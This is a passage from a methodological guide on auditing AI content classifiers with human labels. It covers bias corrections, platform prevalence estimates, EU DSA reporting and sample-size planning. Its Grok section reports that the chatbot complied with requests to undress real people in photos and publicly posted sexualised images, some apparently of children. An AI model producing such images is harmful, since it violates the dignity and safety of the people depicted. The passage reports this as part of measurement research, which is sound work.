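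Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) give a general rule in *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists. If a researcher regresses the model's labels on a variable such as party, the bias in the coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variable. In the invented collection, the classifier overstates the share of threats by 2.35 points for party A and by 6.15 points for party B. The difference, 3.8 points, is exactly the false gap in the flags. The researcher can therefore run the same regression on the errors in a random human-labelled sample and subtract the resulting coefficient from the original one. This is PPI applied to a comparison. Using DSL's adjusted labels in the regression makes a similar correction.

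A classifier can distort a comparison between groups even when its error rates are the same for both. If 4% of posts to party A and 6% of posts to party B were threats, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% for both would flag 8.4% and 10.1%, shrinking the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.7. With several variables in a regression, the distortion is harder to predict. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

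Ludwig and colleagues had several GPT models label the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and examined how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size of the relationship or even its direction. They then simulated a researcher with 5,000 bills, 250 of them labelled by trained people. The results corrected with those 250 labels were close to unbiased for every combination of model and prompt, and their confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

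An audit that compares groups needs enough human labels in each group, especially where the model is least accurate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies this to groups of raters, collecting more labels from demographic groups whose judgements the LLM is likely to predict badly.

### Do corrections lead to better conclusions?

The largest test so far is a study by Baumann and colleagues of "LLM hacking", their name for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt. They compared conclusions drawn from 13 million LLM labels with those that human labels supported. One of the study's hypotheses was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

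The 31% risk of a wrong conclusion for the best models is an average over two kinds of hypothesis. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. Even accurate labels could lead to the wrong conclusion, and in one task some labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half of the time.

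Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones, without any statistical correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. DSL reduced this rate substantially, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses also missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

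This trade-off is a weaker argument against correction than it seems. The "correct" conclusions often came from thousands of human labels, and no method can reliably find small effects with only 100. An uncorrected analysis finds more of them partly because it reports more effects overall, including false ones. A corrected analysis has wider confidence intervals, which reflect how little the researcher knows. In some of the smaller datasets, 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the items, so the LLM's labels could add little.

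Corrections do better in studies that measure the size of the error instead of counting significant results. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared PPI and DSL on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, PPI estimated regression coefficients more accurately than the human labels alone did, and DSL was usually better still. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL was worse than both PPI and the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They used at least 200 human labels because both methods became unstable with fewer. For the congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues found that the corrected estimate was always more precise on average than the 250 human labels alone, and they got similar results with only 125.

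The most recent comparison, Wang and Li's *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), uses newer models. It used 300 human-labelled comments to estimate how hate speech differed between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and 450 human-labelled events to estimate how types of protest differed between years and regions. The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points, treating the human labels for the full dataset as correct.

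| Task and model | LLM labels, uncorrected | Plain PPI | DSL | DSL with probabilities | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 | 5.99 | 4.86 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 | 5.67 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 6.25 | 4.81 | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.98 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 4.12 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.47 | 5.34 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 5.19 |
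| Protests, Qwen3-32B | 3.41 | 5.40 | 4.40 | 4.30 | 5.19 |

DSL beat the human labels alone in every row, while plain PPI never did, as in the invented collection. For the protests, however, the uncorrected labels came closest to the truth with all three models. A good model's bias can be smaller than the random error introduced by a correction based on a few hundred labels. Claude Sonnet 5's uncorrected labels were the best of its five options for protests but the second worst for hate speech, and a researcher couldn't have predicted either result without human labels. It makes sense to publish both the raw and the corrected figures, and to rely on the corrected one for the margin of error.

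The column headed "DSL with probabilities" shows an easy improvement. Wang and Li asked each model for the probability of every category, and compared using all the probabilities with keeping only the most likely category. The probabilities don't have to be accurate to help, because DSL uses the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the probabilities. For the protests, using all of them reduced the number of human labels needed by about 7% to 11% at small sample sizes.

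Correction also makes it harder to manipulate results. Baumann and colleagues found that someone could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and prompts they tested. Ludwig and colleagues point out that after correction, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity. Someone could still try 50 prompts and publish the most favorable corrected result, so researchers should choose the model and prompt before they see the results.

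### What every correction depends on

All of these methods rely on the human labels, and none can correct for a badly designed audit. The table shows the average estimated share of threats in the invented collection, after correction with PPI or sampling weights, when one thing goes wrong in the audit.

| Flaw in the audit | Corrected share of threats |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Raters check only flagged posts | 4.5% |
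| The auditor drops the 6% of posts that are borderline | 6.4% |
| Raters see the classifier's labels and accept half of its errors | 7.1% |
| Blind raters mislabel a random 5% of posts | 9.5% |

Every item must have some chance of being selected, and the auditor must know that chance. If raters check only flagged posts, the estimate will leave out the 500 missed threats. If someone picks posts because they look interesting, no formula can correct for the selection, because nobody knows each post's chance of being picked. The simplest safeguard is to let a computer draw the sample and to save each item's chance of selection with its label.

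Excluding posts after drawing the sample is just as damaging. If the auditor drops borderline posts, the classifier's count still includes them, but the correction is based only on errors in clear posts. An auditor who wants to exclude a kind of post, such as posts without text, should remove it from the whole collection before drawing the sample and say that the estimate covers only the rest. This isn't possible for posts that can be identified as borderline only by reading them, so raters need to label those too. If nobody can, the auditor can report a range. With all 6,000 borderline posts unresolved, the share of threats could be from 4% to 10%.

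Finally, Wang and Li note that a correction can bring the model's labels into line with the human ones but can't remove systematic errors in the human labels. In the last row of the table, the "corrected" share is even further from the truth than the classifier's raw 9.25%, because the careless raters produce as many false alarms as the classifier (4,750) but only half as many misses to offset them. One remedy, which takes few extra labels when a category is rare, is to recheck every post that a rater calls a threat. Suppose a second, equally careless rater did this blind, and only posts that both called threats counted. The corrected share would fall from 9.5% to 4.75%, with about 10% more labels.

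## How do platforms and outside investigators check their classifiers?

A platform can draw an audit sample from a complete record of what its users posted and viewed, while outside investigators have only the public posts they manage to collect. Both now use AI models for most of the labelling and have people check a small part of it, so their figures depend heavily on which labels people check and how.

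### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest, a site for sharing and collecting images, estimates every day what percentage of views goes to content that breaks a given rule. Dobi and colleagues at the company count views instead of posts because a post's audience can range from nobody to a huge number of people.

Pinterest samples roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy each day. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. For three policies, adding the score made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they were when items were selected by views alone. An LLM then labels every sampled item using its images, its title and the text of the policy.

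The estimate has to undo this preference for risky items. If the chance of selection is proportional to views × score, dividing an item's views by that chance leaves a number proportional to 1 / score. So

estimated share = (sum of 1 / score for rule-breaking items) / (sum of 1 / score for all sampled items).

Suppose 2% of views go to items with a score of 0.5, and a fifth of those views are of rule-breaking items. The other 98% go to items with a score of 0.01, where one view in 500 is of a rule-breaking item. The true share is 0.6%. A sample of 1,000 would hold about 505 high-scoring items, 101 of them rule-breaking, and 495 low-scoring items, one of them rule-breaking. High-scoring items count as 2 each and low-scoring ones as 100, so the estimate is (101 × 2 + 1 × 100) / (505 × 2 + 495 × 100), or 0.6%. This matches the true share, but a third of the estimate comes from the one rule-breaking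 low-scoring item. If the LLM wrongly flagged another low-scoring item, the estimate would be 0.8%.

Before Pinterest starts using the estimates, policy experts review the LLM's prompt and label a "gold set" of items, on which the LLM must reach a minimum score. Afterwards, human reviewers check a random subset of each day's items, and Pinterest retests the LLM on refreshed gold sets. Dobi and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers can see the LLM's labels.

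Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, but the calculation treats the LLM's labels as correct, so the interval covers only sampling error. Pinterest can reliably detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average, which implies that the daily interval extends about 7% to 9% of the estimate on either side. Labelling errors can be much larger than sampling error. In the earlier example, where the true share and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, an LLM with 90% recall would produce an estimate of 0.19%, with an interval from about 0.175% to 0.205%, well above the true share.

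A constant error would leave the trend intact, but if a model update raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the reported share would rise by about 10%, enough to look like a real change. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section as an option, but Pinterest leaves it out of the main figure for simplicity and monitors the LLM's error rates instead. Such a small change is hard to detect because it means 12 false alarms instead of 10 in 10,000 harmless items.

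Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that labelling quality and shifts in topic often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and that a larger sample doesn't help when labelling is the problem. Pinterest keeps the actual shares for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not the results.

### The Dear Algo audit

Meta has published a smaller audit in enough detail for readers to recalculate some of the results. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets users write requests such as "more NBA news". An LLM labels posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request, and the strictest setting lets through only those it labels relevant. The audit mainly measured the LLM's precision, which is the share of these posts that people also called relevant.

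The researchers started with 48,876 pairs of a request and a post from eight days in July 2026. They drew 90 pairs that the LLM had labelled irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant. Six blinded raters supplied three ratings per pair, and all three ratings matched for 118 of the 300 pairs. A seventh blinded rater settled 178 disputed pairs, and the researchers excluded the other four because there was too little evidence to judge them.

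The table shows the sampling weights and what they imply for the whole collection.

| LLM's label | Pairs in the collection | Pairs drawn | Weight | Relevant according to raters | Estimated number in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 2,212 | 90 | 24.6 | 16 | 393 |
| Partly relevant | 14,138 | 120 | 117.8 | 76 | 8,954 |
| Relevant | 32,526 | 90 | 361.4 | 84 | 30,358 |

Precision comes from the last row alone. One of its 90 pairs was excluded, so precision is 84 of 89, or 94.4%, with a 95% interval from 88.8% to 98.9%.

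Recall has to be calculated with the weights because the sample contains far too few of the pairs that the LLM labelled relevant. In the raw sample, the LLM let through only 84 of the 176 pairs that raters called relevant (48%). Wang and colleagues give these counts and comment that the strict setting sacrifices coverage for precision. With the weights, recall is 30,358 / 39,705, or about 76%, and the four exclusions hardly affect it. The strict setting therefore loses about a quarter of the relevant posts.

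With the weights applied, raters would call about 82% of all the pairs relevant, so a system that let everything through would have a precision of about 82%. The LLM raises this to 94%, which is useful but less impressive than 94% looks without that baseline.

The seventh rater judged the pairs on which the first raters disagreed, regardless of the LLM's label, so the choice of pairs didn't favour the LLM. But initial agreement was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.25, and the seventh rater alone supplied the final label for 60% of the pairs. The first raters had no majority on 13 of the 89 pairs that determine precision, and the seventh called nine of those 13 relevant. Precision could have been anywhere from 84% to 99%, depending on how those 13 were labelled.

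Wang and colleagues report two alternative calculations of precision that leave out the seventh rater. Precision is 88.0% in a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter than others, and 85.6% if every original vote counts equally within its pair. They also disclose that they chose precision as the main measure after seeing the labels. A reasonable reading of the result is that precision is roughly 85% to 95%.

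### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit other people's photos with its chatbot, Grok. Many asked it to undress the people in them, and Grok posted the results publicly. Three groups soon published counts of these images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. CCDH classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, and extrapolated to totals of 3,002,712 and 23,338, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gave a separate estimate in the *New York Times*. An earlier count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) from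 the European research group AI Forensics, analysed images from the week the trend began.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Women, in images that a model judged sexual | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
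| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 231 on X. For a rare kind of image, the 95% margin of error on the number found is roughly twice the square root of that number. The 101 images of children in the sample could therefore easily have been 81 or 121, so the estimated total of 23,338 is better read as about 23,000, give or take 4,500. The sampling error for all sexualised images is much smaller relative to the total, about 30,000 either side of 3 million.

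These margins assume that every label is correct. A CCDH spokesperson told SW Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the figures came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample". Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini labelled the images with an F1 of 95% and that people checked all the images of children. It doesn't mention whether the reviewers worked blind or how CCDH chose the images used to calculate F1.

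F1 alone can't show whether a count is too high or too low, because it treats false alarms and misses alike. It does set limits, provided that it comes from a similar mix of images. If a classifier flags *N* items, the true number is

- *N* × F1 / (2 − F1) if all its errors are false alarms;
- *N* × (2 − F1) / F1 if all its errors are misses.

For CCDH's 3 million images, an F1 of 0.95 gives a range of 2.7 to 3.3 million, about ten times as wide as the range from sampling error. In *A Home for Hate*, a report on antisemitism on social media, GPT-4o labelled 679,584 posts antisemitic with an F1 of 0.85. By the same formulas, the true number could be from about 502,000 to 919,000. Publishing precision and recall separately would narrow either range to a single estimate.

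The hand check matters most for the images of children. If GPT-4.1-mini had mislabelled just one adult in 200 as a child, it would have produced about 100 false alarms in the sample, as many as the final count. Checking every image labelled as a child removes these errors with little work. But reviewers who see only those images already know how the model labelled them, and they can't find any children it missed. Each missed image in the sample would add another 231 to the total.

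Conger and colleagues' sample was so large that random sampling error would be negligible, but they don't say whether they chose the sample at random. They had people check only "a selection" of the images, and they report no error rates. Bouchaud reports that a manual examination of 100 images "confirmed" the proportions. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the check could have missed a substantial error. The proportions can also match even when the classifier mislabels images, if its mistakes cancel out.

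CCDH counted men, women and children, while Conger and colleagues counted only women, which explains part of the gap between 65% and 41%. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's images, about 53% of its sample showed sexualised women, which would close half of the gap. The rest could come from differences in what each model classified as sexual, different dates or labelling errors. About 43% of Bouchaud's images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the *Times* figure, but the definitions and dates differ too much for this to confirm the *Times* figure.

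The counts of children differ more. Gemini, the Google model that Bouchaud used, judged that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Chance can't explain a difference this large. CCDH had a broader definition of "sexualised", and most of Bouchaud's period came before the surge. Conger and colleagues put Grok's output at 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the next nine.

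### A later count, and what it may have missed

X restricted the feature in January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok generated an image. Qwen3.5, an open model, flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly requested sexualised images of real people and Grok complied. One person reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 requests in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

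The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions, because this definition is much narrower than CCDH's. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which updates Bouchaud's report, provides a fairer comparison. It found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

Fontana and colleagues give a range of 2.94% to 3.05% for their estimate, but the range reflects only how they treated those 57 requests. Using a single reviewer adds uncertainty that the range doesn't include. They used only one to limit people's exposure to disturbing images, which is a good reason to keep human checks small, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might have judged some cases differently.

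Missed conversations are a bigger concern. To estimate how many there were, three of the researchers independently labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The model's recall was 98.5% for recognising requests and 98.3% for recognising Grok's compliance, so they concluded that misses were probably limited. But these figures are unweighted, even though each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 474 unflagged conversations.

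Recall of 98.3% in a sample this size implies that the model missed one conversation. If that conversation met both criteria, the estimated number of missed cases is 474, recall is about 76%, and the share of conversations with sexualised images is 4.0%, not 3%. Because this estimate relies on a single miss, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 8.2%. The human review removed the model's false alarms, as CCDH's did for images of children, but nobody reviewed the other 47,298 unflagged conversations.

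### What EU law requires platforms to report

The European Commission opened an investigation of X in early 2026, partly over Grok's images, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 15 of the same law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, including classifiers. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

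The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a standard form for meeting this duty. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each moderation system. They can choose how to calculate the figures but must describe their method. The instructions don't require a random sample, blind raters or a minimum number of labels.

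Checking a classifier only "for automatically removed content" is a problem for measuring recall, because the posts it missed are still online. If a platform deleted all 9,250 flagged posts in the invented collection and audited only those, the audit would include none of the missed posts.

| Measure | Removed posts only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy | 48.6% | 94.8% |
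| Recall | 100% | 90% |

Among removed posts, accuracy equals precision, and recall is 100% for any classifier that finds at least one threat. To report a meaningful recall, the platform must also have people label some of the posts it left online. For example, it can send a random sample of posts to human reviewers regardless of how the classifier labeled them, as Google did in its trial.

The first reports on the standard form came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* combines the reports of 30 services for the second half of 2025, including Google's, Meta's and TikTok's, for comparison. Even on a shared form, the numbers may not be comparable, because one platform could measure recall on a random sample of everything posted and another on a test set of obvious violations. Readers need each platform's description of its method,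 which is in a separate part of the report, before they can treat a higher number as better performance.

The same part of the report must include a measure of how much illegal or rule-breaking content users see. The measure suggested on the form is the percentage of all views that are of such content, which Pinterest estimates. This figure covers what the whole moderation system fails to stop, so it can reveal a problem that a classifier's precision can't.

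Britain may rely more on independent checks of software that detects terrorism or child sexual abuse material. Developers would apply for accreditation against minimum standards of accuracy. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, contains sample questions for an audit-based assessment.

### Why appeals give a different error rate

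Platforms must also report how many users complained about moderation decisions and how many of those decisions they reversed. Using reversals to measure error requires no extra labelling, but it may miss most of the wrong decisions because users choose whether to appeal.

Suppose again that the platform deletes all 9,250 flagged posts, 4,750 of them by mistake. One in ten people whose harmless posts it deleted appeals, and so does one in 50 of those who posted threats. That makes 475 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. If reviewers grant 80% of the justified appeals and 5% of the others, they will reverse about 385 decisions.

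| Way of calculating the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 4.2% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 68% |
| Blind review of a random sample of removals (expected result) | 51.4% |

A platform that counted every unreversed removal as correct would report a precision of 95.8%, when the true figure is 48.6%. The share of appeals that succeed overstates the error rate in this example, but it could as easily understate it if many people appealed without good reason. Neither figure has a fixed relationship to the error rate.

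Both can also change while the classifier stays the same. If a simpler appeal form doubled the number of appeals of each kind, reversals as a share of removals would rise from 4.2% to 8.3%. If speakers of one language were half as likely to appeal as everyone else, the classifier would appear to make half as many mistakes in that language.

Appeals aren't blind, either. The reviewer knows that the platform removed the post and that its author objects, which may bias the decision in either direction. Reviewers can also reverse a removal for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as new context from the author.

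Missed threats are even less likely to show up, because nobody appeals when their own threat stays online. The DSA form does include complaints from people who reported a post and objected when the platform left it up, but these cover only cases where someone did both. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

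Appeals are still useful for finding particular kinds of mistake, such as a slang term that the classifier keeps misreading. To measure precision, the platform could have blind raters label 200 random removals, mixed with posts it left online. In the invented collection, this would put the estimate within about 7 points of the true 48.6%, however many people appealed.

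## How many items are needed, and what should be reported?

If a rater agrees with the classifier on 90 of 100 random posts, agreement across the whole collection could still be several points above or below 90%. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, is a good way to calculate the likely range. For *x* successes among *n* items, with *p* = *x* / *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*² / *n*).

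For agreement on 90 of 100 posts, the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), gives a similar 84.1% to 95.9%, but it fails near 0% and 100%. If the rater agreed on all 100 posts, that formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 96.3% to 100%.

| Correct labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 74.4–96.5% |
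| 90 of 100 | 82.6–94.5% |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1–93.4% |
| 360 of 400 | 86.7–92.6% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. Törnberg's practical minimum for each category goes up to 30 items, which is enough to identify a very bad classifier but not to tell a mediocre one from a good one. Pangakis and colleagues suggest 250 to 1,250 random items, and more if fewer than 1% are positive.

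The total number of items matters less than the number used to calculate each measure. A random sample of 400 posts from the invented collection would include only about 20 threats. If the classifier caught 18 of them, its recall across the whole collection could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### Why recall costs the most

Suppose an auditor checks 100 unflagged posts and finds no threats. If 3% of all unflagged posts were threats, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, so the audit can barely rule out a rate of 3%. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 2,700 threats. Since it caught 4,500, its recall could be as low as 62%.

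If an audit finds no cases among *n* items, the true share could still be as high as about 3 / *n*. This "rule of three" gives a one-sided 95% limit, which is about 3% for 100 items. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 3.7%.

An auditor needs about 380 flagged posts to estimate this classifier's precision to within 5 points. Estimating its recall that closely takes about 2,200 unflagged posts, because only one unflagged post in 180 is a threat.

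Even a small check of unflagged items can reveal a serious problem, though. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million messages to chatbots for insults, threats and other mistreatment. They used a list of text patterns and the labels of an automated moderation system, and at least one of the two flagged 4.96% of messages. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found four missed cases (13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). Even if the true rate were 5.5% and every flag were correct, the two detectors together would have found fewer than half of all cases. The 29 messages came from the beginning of the data and may not be typical, but the result is a good reason to check more unflagged messages.

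### Dividing the ratings between flagged and unflagged posts

The best split depends on what the auditor wants to know. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for 400 accurately labelled posts from the invented collection, after weighting. For recall, the actual interval extends further below the estimate than above it.

| Flagged / unflagged posts | Precision | Recall | Share of threats |
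|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 100 | ±5.7 points | ±24 points | ±1.4 points |
| 200 / 200 | ±6.9 points | ±17 points | ±1.1 points |
| 100 / 300 | ±9.8 points | ±14 points | ±1.2 points |
| 30 / 370 | ±17.9 points | ±13 points | ±1.8 points |

An even split between flagged and unflagged posts is close to the best choice for estimating the number of threats. For estimating recall, about 93% of the posts should be unflagged, but going that far makes the precision estimate much worse and barely improves the recall estimate. A sample of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged posts is a reasonable compromise.

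The best split for counting threats follows from a standard rule: to estimate a total, the number of items drawn from each group should be proportional to

size of the group × √(share of positives × share of negatives).

Here, that means about 41% flagged posts and 59% unflagged ones. The auditor doesn't know the shares of positives and negatives beforehand, but can guess them from a small pilot. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two practical ways to apply the rule to estimates of accuracy.

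### Looking where the model is unsure

An auditor who divides the unflagged posts further can use the same rule. The auditor can find doubtful posts by running the classifier several times and checking whether its answer changes. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times, with a setting that adds randomness to the answers. GPT-4 gave the same label every time for 85.1% of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest.

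But GPT-4 labelled most texts the same way every time, so those texts still contain most of its errors. Together with its average accuracy of 85.5%, these figures imply that the share is about two-thirds.

Suppose that the invented classifier is uncertain about 5,000 of its 90,750 unflagged posts, and that these include 300 of the 500 missed threats. By the rule above, 22% of the unflagged sample should come from the 5,000 doubtful posts and 78% from the others. This estimates the number of missed threats as precisely as a sample 59% larger would without dividing the posts into two groups. If the auditor instead took 80% of the sample from the doubtful posts, the margin of error would be 39% wider than without dividing them. If they sampled only doubtful posts, they would never find the other 200 missed threats, and the recall they calculated would be about 94% however many posts they checked.

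Part of the sample must therefore be drawn at random from the posts the model labels with high confidence. The group with almost no threats is so large here that it needs most of the ratings. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends concentrating on groups with a middling share of violations, because groups with almost none need few samples, but that advice suits groups of similar size.

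*Agile Modeling* (2023), a paper on building image classifiers quickly, describes sorting images into ten bands by score and having people rate some from each. The researchers chose not to weight the results, partly because the lowest band would get an extremely large weight. Their method finds many hard examples for a stress test, but the resulting precision and recall apply only to that artificial mix of images.

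### More posts or more raters?

Suppose an auditor has *B* ratings and gives each post *k* of them. The variance of an estimated share, which is the square of its standard error, is

(*k* × variance between posts + variance between raters on the same post) / *B*.

This is smallest when *k* is 1, so labeling more posts is usually better than relabeling the same ones. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found something similar when it used some raters' labels to predict those of a whole panel. On three collections of conversations, a second extra label improved the predictions less than 40% as much as the first. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading the labels across more items beat concentrating them in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14.

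However, the formula only covers random error. If raters mistake 1% of harmless posts for threats, labelling more posts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct that error. The extra ratings are then better used for a second opinion on every post labelled a threat, as described earlier.

More raters per item can also be better than more items when the auditor wants to measure the range of people's opinions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements. Extra ratings per item helped more than extra items for two measures that depend on how far the models' scores are from people's, but extra items helped more for a third, which counts how often each model wins.

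The number of raters also matters, because a rater who is strict about one post will tend to be strict about the next. This makes 400 ratings from one person less informative than 100 from each of four. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking such habits into account increased the number of ratings needed. For one collection of toxic comments, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

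### Posts that come in clusters

Online posts are often copies of one another or parts of the same argument. In the data used by Zeng and colleagues, 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. The category for attempts to override a chatbot's rules had 6,403 flags but only 2,199 different texts.

If an auditor draws individual posts at random, the ordinary interval is still valid for that collection, copies included. It becomes too narrow if they draw whole threads, or if they use the result to predict how the classifier will do on other threads. The usual correction divides the number of posts by

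1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of sampled posts per thread and *r* is how strongly results within a thread resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 200 flagged posts from 40 threads, five from each, and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The sample is only as informative as 67 unrelated posts, and the margin of error for precision grows from 7 points to 12. An auditor who doesn't know *r* can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole threads instead of single posts.

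### Fix the prompt and the definition first

A prompt will score too well on the items used to improve it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 100 posts, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 91% on those posts but average 85% on new ones. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the researcher can't tell how much smaller without new posts.

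Pangakis and colleagues split their human-labelled texts into two sets, using the first to compare GPT-4's answers with the human labels and revise the codebook at most once, and the second to measure performance. The revisions usually improved accuracy slightly, but recall fell in more tasks than it rose. A new prompt can therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms, so earlier estimates of both may no longer apply.

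The model has to stay the same too. Törnberg advises using one fixed version throughout a project, because companies can change the models behind their chatbots without notice. If a company withdraws a model after the audit, an auditor can test its replacement on the same human labels, as long as nobody has used those labels to adjust the prompt.

Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested.

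### A complete audit with 600 ratings

The following plan for the invented collection estimates precision, recall and the number of threats. The 600 ratings don't include the pilot.

1. **Write everything down.** The auditor records the definition, prompt, model version, settings and any exclusions, removes all the posts used in the pilot or for tuning, and runs the classifier on the rest.
2. **Draw the sample.** A computer picks 100 flagged posts and 300 unflagged ones at random. Each flagged post has a weight of 92.5 and each unflagged one a weight of 302.5.
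3. **Hide the labels.** The auditor shuffles all 400 posts together and divides them among four raters who didn't help to build the classifier. The raters see each post with its thread, but not the classifier's output or the group it came from.
4. **Rate every post once.** Raters choose "threat", "harmless" or "unclear". For unclear posts, they also give their best guess and say whether the problem is missing context or a vague rule.
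5. **Get second opinions.** A different rater labels every post that the first called a threat or unclear, mixed with a random fifth of those the first called harmless.
6. **Settle the difficult posts.** A specialist in assessing threats, who is also blind to all earlier labels, judges the unclear posts and any on which the two raters differed.
7. **Compare.** Only after saving the final labels does the auditor match them with the classifier's.

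In steps 5 and 6, auditors use only the human labels to select posts for another look. Selecting posts because their human labels differ from the classifier's would tend to raise the classifier's score.

Suppose the first raters label 42 of the flagged posts as threats, 30 as harmless and 28 as unclear. They label two of the unflagged posts as threats, 287 as harmless and 11 as unclear. These counts give the following budget.

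| Stage | Ratings |
|---|---|
| First rating of every post | 400 |
| Second rating of posts called threats or unclear | 83 |
| Second rating of a random fifth of posts called harmless | 63 |
| Specialist's rating of 39 unclear posts and up to 15 disagreements | 54 |
| **Total** | **600** |

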